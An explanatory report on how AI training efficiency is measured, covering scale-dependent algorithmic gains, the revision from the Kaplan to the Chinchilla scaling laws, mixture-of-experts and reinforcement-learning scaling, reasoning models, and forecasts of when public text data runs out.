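The rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their training compute, which grows each year at the usual rate for notable models. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is 0%.

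Both calculations are correct. The comparison with LSTMs shows 11-fold progress over five years, even though nobody invented anything in that time. In the notation R(A, K), the knowledge K has not changed, so the compute needed for any fixed ability A has not fallen. The 63% comes from measuring the same switch away from LSTMs at a higher ability each year.

Developers already use Transformers, so they cannot save compute by switching from LSTMs again. The gain over LSTMs grew 1.63-fold a year, but that is no reason to expect the compute needed for some future ability to fall at the same rate, about 39% a year.

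This scale dependence may also explain why the fit to published models produced such a smooth trend. Compute rose steadily over the same years, so an old invention whose benefit grows with scale would look like a steady supply of new ones.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360-fold gain depends heavily on the LSTM and Transformer scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponents, which also alters the losses predicted for runs they had already done, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case.

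The statistical error in the fitted exponents is small, at most 0.001. Poor tuning of the older design is a bigger worry. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. A better way to train large LSTMs could make the gap much smaller.

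Earlier studies disagree about whether a new design changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues, who found the same data-scaling exponent for LSTMs and a related design, and Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models.

Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that he thinks scale dependence is an important part of the explanation, but he doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. The paper's first version extrapolated its trends by about five orders of magnitude, and Ho notes that the strength of the scale dependence could change over that range. He adds that AI capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

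Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, although better data might change the slope of the line as well as shift it. Their main accounting also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute.

The experiments do avoid the selection problem that Whitfill described, because the researchers chose both the algorithm and the amount of compute.

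### Evidence from other methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They trained small GPT-style models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 across both sizes. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one performing roughly as well as the baseline.

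Sanderson and colleagues also estimated the gain from the Transformer itself, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train and the base Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of over 20. A similar comparison for the larger Transformer gave about 50. These values fall between the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models and the 352 they extrapolated to 2023, as one would expect if the gain grows with compute, but the two studies used different tasks and competing systems.

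The constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts is more doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage over dense models grows with compute, and predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its capacity for each token. If that is right, the growth rate measured against dense Transformers is above 0%. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same exponents as for dense models when it counts only the active parameters, and identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but these fall outside the period they studied.

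Some gains shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training), carefully tuning each one on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. The best newer optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

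### Progress at fixed compute

If much of the measured gain came from larger training runs, progress should look slower when compute stays the same. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, makes this comparison with numbers from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400-fold as training compute grew, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halved about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second.

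Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, without which the halving time at 10^18 FLOP would be far longer. The calculation also used the constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts, which Forethought thinks is probably too low at large scales.

These figures cover pre-training loss, and the effect of scale in post-training is much less clear. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems on its own before training can reward it. Small models do this less often, and several studies found that their improvement levels off early. Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of training changes with scale.

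Small models have improved a lot on benchmarks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. This is consistent with the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, because the 50-fold figure covers later years and includes gains from better data and distillation.

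Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. In their model, compute has the same effect throughout the period and algorithmic gains are equal at every scale. So if a new method helps large models most, some of its benefit will be attributed to compute.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what small runs can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that this progress favoured large runs, but suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were expanding their compute and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed supply of chips, they might put more effort into methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

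### Large developers and small tests

A scale-dependent innovation gives a larger gain to a developer with more compute. In the example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a developer whose runs are a thousand times larger gets four times the gain from the same published idea. The best-funded developers therefore benefit most from some better algorithms, which weakens the common argument that better algorithms will soon let small developers do whatever large ones do.

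Small developers could still catch up eventually on some measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed but who benefits from better chips and shared methods. If a measure has an upper limit, such as a test score of 100%, the gap between them eventually closes. Scale-dependent progress acts like faster growth in the larger developer's budget, so it can delay the catch-up but not prevent it. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap need not close.

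Scale dependence also makes research harder to plan. Laboratories usually try ideas on small models first because large runs are expensive, so they can end up rejecting a method that would be valuable at full scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the error in the Kaplan rule lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs were very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

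Small tests can also favour the wrong method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight post-training algorithms in about 240 runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of the algorithms changed with model size. All the models came from one family, so these particular rankings may not hold for other families.

Forethought concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back AI capabilities for longer than the usual estimate of a threefold yearly fall in compute requirements implies. It also concludes that a government that let training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic research would probably have less success, because large runs make scale-dependent ideas easier to notice. For example, it argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that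 researchers could hardly miss it.

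## How scaling laws were revised

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Since 2020, developers have used scaling laws to make this choice. The two best-known laws give very different answers, and researchers only worked out why in 2024.

### Two ways to spend the same compute

Training compute is about 6ND, so a larger model leaves less compute for text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size N and number of tokens D grow with compute C as

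N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

where ∝ means "in proportion to". In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised this to roughly

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

If compute grows a thousandfold, model size grows about 155-fold and training text only 6.5-fold under the Kaplan rule. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow about 32-fold.

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. Developers then made their models larger without training them on more text. They trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on only 270 billion.

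Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. They got 0.50 by training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noting which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They got 0.49 by finding the best model size for each of nine fixed compute budgets, and 0.46 by fitting their formula for loss to all the runs. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, they estimated that the best model would have between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, and they built Chinchilla at the top of that range.

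The formula shows where Gopher's compute went to waste. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted it to the same experiments and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The losses in this table come from their constants:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
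| Extra loss from limited model size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. By the same formula, a model with 45 billion parameters trained on 920 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss. It would have needed three times as much text as Gopher but only about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what the 6ND rule gives for Gopher. This saving is for Gopher alone, whereas the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assigned to the same correction compares the two rules at the compute typical of 2023.

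The revised scaling laws raised the compute estimate for anyone who planned by model size. Training a trillion-parameter model on the 300 billion tokens typical at the time would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of that size is only worth training with 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens, about 70 times as much compute and text. No one was using nearly that much text, and they warned that collecting good data would become as important as engineering.

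The direct test of the rule compared only two large models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. But it beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and later studies have supported the rule.

### Why the Kaplan rule was wrong

The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed for the disagreement, mattered little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then changed one part of the setup at a time, using over 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

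| Setup, with each change added in turn | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

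The last layer of a language model turns its internal results into a probability for every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted a model's size and compute. This excluded about 10% of the compute for large models but about 90% for the smallest, so the counted size grew faster than the real size.

The warm-up is the opening part of a training run, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. On a small compute budget, the best run often ended before the warm-up did, or soon after. Small models needed extra text to get through the warm-up, and models trained on larger budgets needed little more text than that. It therefore seemed that nearly all additional compute should go toward making the model larger.

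Small models also received too few parameter updates, only a few hundred per run, because each batch held about half a million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for it mathematically, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size and other settings separately for each model. Their results matched Chinchilla even with a constant learning rate, so the learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised was not essential.

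*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains most of the discrepancy between the two laws with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had also left out the embedding parameters, the stored numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the parameter count in the Chinchilla formula and looked only at models in Kaplan's size range, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

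Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues found that the count explained less than half of it in their experiments. Both studies found that the mistakes mattered mainly in small models, and Kaplan and colleagues trained no models above 1.5 billion parameters. Their rule described their own runs reasonably well but failed when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger.

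Kaplan and colleagues also fitted loss to compute without a floor. By their formula, lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 takes 87 times as much compute. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes about 1,600 times as much, because 2.0 is close to the floor of 1.82. The comparison is rough because the two formulas describe different collections of text, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on the shape of the curve.

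### Errors in Chinchilla's own fit

The Chinchilla paper contained a mistake too. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered the data for 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs. When they fitted the formula to this data, their constants differed from the published ones.

Part of the error in the Chinchilla paper's scaling law came from rounding. The paper gave the data exponent β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The more serious error was in the fitting program. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

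The same fault made the results look far too certain. The paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent from this method. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and that the paper probably used fewer than 500. Their own estimate of the exponent was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. At Gopher's budget, a ratio of 70 gives a model with just under 40 billion parameters, which explains the low end of their range. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with their other two methods. Developers who used 20 tokens per parameter were unaffected, but anyone who planned from the published formula would have built models that were too small and collected too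 much data.

Later checks have mostly supported the 20-to-1 ratio. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found the ratio close to optimal on the Pile, a public text collection, and estimated that the penalty for missing the optimum was about the same at every scale. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by the designs it described. The ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. But adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model changed the trend, much as leaving out the embeddings had misled Kaplan and colleagues.

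The best ratio of training tokens to parameters still depends on the data and the model's design. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the width, depth and training settings of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and found that these choices affect the recommendations drawn from a fitted scaling law.

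### How far the newest fits can reach

Recent work has tested how well scaling laws predict runs much larger than the ones used to fit them. The best result comes from Marin, an open AI research project. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team forecast the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run before carrying it out, using 1/300 of the run's compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Under the constants estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, an error of that size is equivalent to a difference of about 11% in compute. The model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter.

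Such accuracy is not guaranteed. Researchers often estimate the Chinchilla formula's five constants from only a few dozen training runs, so very different constants can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest training run, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by 14-fold to 146-fold.

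Part of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure left errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better fitting would not remove all of the spread. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible one that still differed 74.6-fold. They recommend reporting the range of good fits instead of a single curve. The Marin team had an easier task because it decided in advance how model size and other settings would grow with compute, and only had to predict results for those settings.

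A different formula can also make predictions more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one set of runs, the combined formula cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds, although the error hardly changed for the predictions that extrapolated furthest.

### Smaller models trained for longer

The Chinchilla rule does not count the computation needed to use the model after training, which is about 2N operations per token. Many developers therefore train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends. The table uses the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to compare three models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

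| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^10 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30% more compute to train than the 70-billion-parameter model and half as much to run. The saving offsets the extra training compute once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Halving the size again quadruples the training compute, which the saving offsets only after 66 trillion tokens. The last row also goes far beyond the original experiments, which used at most 500 billion training tokens.

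Researchers began adding the expected number of users to scaling laws in 2023. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out that this early work assumed a model answers each question once. Developers can also have a model produce many answers and pick the best. Each attempt takes less compute with a smaller model. When the paper accounts for both the compute used by repeated attempts and their benefit, it finds that training well past the Chinchilla point is the best use of compute.

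If someone took the compute used to train the 35-billion-parameter model as the amount required to reach its loss, they would overestimate the requirement by 30%. For the smallest model, they would overestimate it fivefold.

### Rules for mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, training compute is about six times the product of active parameters and training tokens, and developers have to choose the total number of parameters separately. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on dense models, so it does not directly apply to mixture-of-experts models.

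*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* reviews experiments in which adding experts at a fixed compute budget shifted the optimum towards more text and fewer active parameters. It also describes Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with less than a seventh of the compute. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the optimal share of compute for the experts, relative to attention, grows with the total budget.

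Operation counts alone may not be enough to choose a design. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained models at Amazon with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of operations, their fitted loss kept falling as the share of active parameters shrank to 1.5%, the lowest their data covered, so choosing by operation count alone would always mean choosing the sparsest model in that range.

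Sparse models are harder to run efficiently, however, because the chips have to store all the experts and exchange tokens. Sarkar and colleagues calculated what four server nodes with Nvidia B200 chips could do in five days. When less than about 4% of the parameters were active, the chips could not complete the planned number of operations in that time. A less sparse model, which made better use of the chips, had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one, slightly more than the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. For these models, the design that needs the fewest FLOP can be a poor choice for a developer who pays for chips by the hour.

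### Compute for reinforcement learning

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning used little compute until recently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, equal to 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between the reasoning models o1 and o3.

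Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours looking for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the pass rate P, the share of attempts at unseen problems that succeed, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, P₀ is the starting pass rate and P_max is the ceiling. At C_mid the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for the compute needed to reach a given pass rate gives

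C = C_mid × ((P − P₀) / (P_max − P))^(1/B)

The compute needed grows without limit as the pass rate P approaches its ceiling, but a better method can raise the ceiling. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This made a pass rate of 0.55 reachable with a finite amount of compute. The improvement can't be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain at that pass rate, because no amount of compute would have reached it with the old method.

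Many popular changes to the training method affected only how quickly a model approached its maximum performance. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones. Starting from a better model also helped. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a large mixture-of-experts model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute of an 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed it, though the larger model took more compute to pre-train.

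These laws don't yet extrapolate as far as those for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which performance rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both curves fitted the measured results almost perfectly and reliably predicted mathematics performance up to about twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning were less stable. Unlike the S-shaped curve, the simpler one has no ceiling, so the two would give very different estimates for a much larger run.

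### Training less and thinking longer

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training this could replace. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. Using this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They assumed that o1 was GPT-4o with added reasoning training.

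Ho and Berg found a gain of around tenfold across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two families of models, with estimates ranging from 1-fold to 100-fold. They had few models to work with and had to guess which reasoning models came from which earlier ones. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken.

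The tenfold figure leaves out the extra compute used at run time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg estimated that the new training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so if the total is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about three.

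Suppose a developer takes the tenfold saving in pre-training compute by training a smaller model, sized by the Chinchilla rule. The model has about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third as much compute. If it generates ten times as many tokens, each answer still takes about three times as much compute as before. Part of the apparent fall in required compute has therefore shifted from training the model to running it. The supply of compute for running models is growing quickly, however. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute.

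### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another increase of that size would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to how little developers had been spending on post-training, typically about 1% as much compute as on pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give the same performance. Epoch AI also judged that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training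 compute. From the original budget, tripling post-training adds $4 million, while tripling pre-training adds $400 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, time and suitable training problems than OpenAI had, while competitors were pressuring it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

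The lower figure covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models arrived.

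Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further growth would require a much larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good text or suitable problems for reinforcement learning.

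## Better data and the supply of data

Measures of software progress usually include gains from better training data. Data is also a resource, and a developer without enough of it may not be able to use more compute well. How much of past progress came from data is therefore a separate question from how much data a future system will need.

### Dividing the gain between data and models

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, and his co-author Han published an experiment on the first question. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe (a model design with its optimiser and settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models with old recipes on new text and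 with new recipes on old text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP per run. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of only about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same kind of shortfall when they combined improvements to the Transformer.

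The largest of these runs used less than 1/50,000 of Gopher's compute, and Patel and Han think better data might matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so training on bad text means it learns less from good text, while a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. Small runs also don't show a benefit of many newer recipes, which were designed to stop big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

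In larger runs, however, the newer collections would have the advantage of size. OpenWebText, the oldest collection, has only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a single pass at up to about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the experiment stopped just below that limit.

The split also depends on the test. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions in English. A coding benchmark might rank the two differently.

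The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but gets far better results. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. If so, better data has reduced the compute needed for the abilities people measure and possibly increased it for some others.

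Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would mean roughly a million-fold gain in efficiency, and Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain it. But he is not sure that better data accounts for the rest, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

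The 12-fold figure also cannot be subtracted from the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. They measured loss on fixed collections of text, and training data that improves a model's answers to exam questions may do little to reduce that loss.

### Forecasts of when public text would run out

The best-known forecasts of data supply come from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the amount of text in the world with the size of the largest training sets, which was growing by more than 50% a year. They estimated the supply of high-quality text, meaning books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words, and the largest training set already had about 2 trillion. *Will we run out of ML data?*, their summary of the results, put the median date for using up the high-quality text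 in 2024. Lower-quality text would last until 2032 or 2040, depending on how they projected demand.

They gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and they did not predict that AI progress would stop in 2024.

In 2024, the same group moved the median date to 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Other researchers had shown that a model could learn from the same text several times, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, up from about 10 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

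| Forecast | Estimated stock | When developers would use it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words (4.6–17 trillion) | 2024 |
| 2022, lower-quality text | 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words | 2032 or 2040 |
| 2024, all usable public text | 300 trillion tokens (100–1,000 trillion), counting repetition | 2028 (80% interval 2026–2032) |

A thirtyfold larger stock of data would last only about four years longer because demand grows exponentially. Epoch AI later estimated that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, which means they grow thirtyfold in about 3.4 years.

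The 2022 forecast was more wrong about supply than about demand. It underestimated how much high-quality text exists, but was roughly right about when developers would use more than its estimate. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence.

For the 2024 forecast, the group projected demand partly from past growth in training sets and partly from growth in compute. Combining the 6ND rule with 20 tokens per parameter gives

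D = √(20 × C / 6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens, close to the whole estimated stock. But developers often use well over 20 tokens per parameter. At five times that ratio, they would use up the stock about a year earlier, with a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP. At 100 times that ratio, they would have used it up in 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues also considered ways to get more text. Adding social media and private messages might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using them would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

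A developer who runs out of text can still improve a model by making it larger. According to the Chinchilla formula, doing this with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens would allow further improvement equivalent to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* kept the forecast that developers might use all public human-written text before 2030, but concluded that data as a whole need not run out by then. Images, video and audio might increase the supply tenfold or more if training on them improves useful abilities enough. Developers can also generate data with AI models.

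### Training on the same text more than once

The evidence on repetition that helped to change the 2024 forecast came from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the number of epochs, or passes through the same text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

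They then replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and their experiments put it at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text |
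|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training for four epochs on the same text is worth nearly as much as training on four times as much unique text, but no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the unique text. Extra parameters also become less useful when the model is very large for the amount of text. Their value falls off faster than that of repetition, so a developer short of text should put most extra compute into more epochs. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommended had a lower loss for the same compute.

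They also found that adding computer code to the training text could double the effective amount of data, even for tests of ordinary language.

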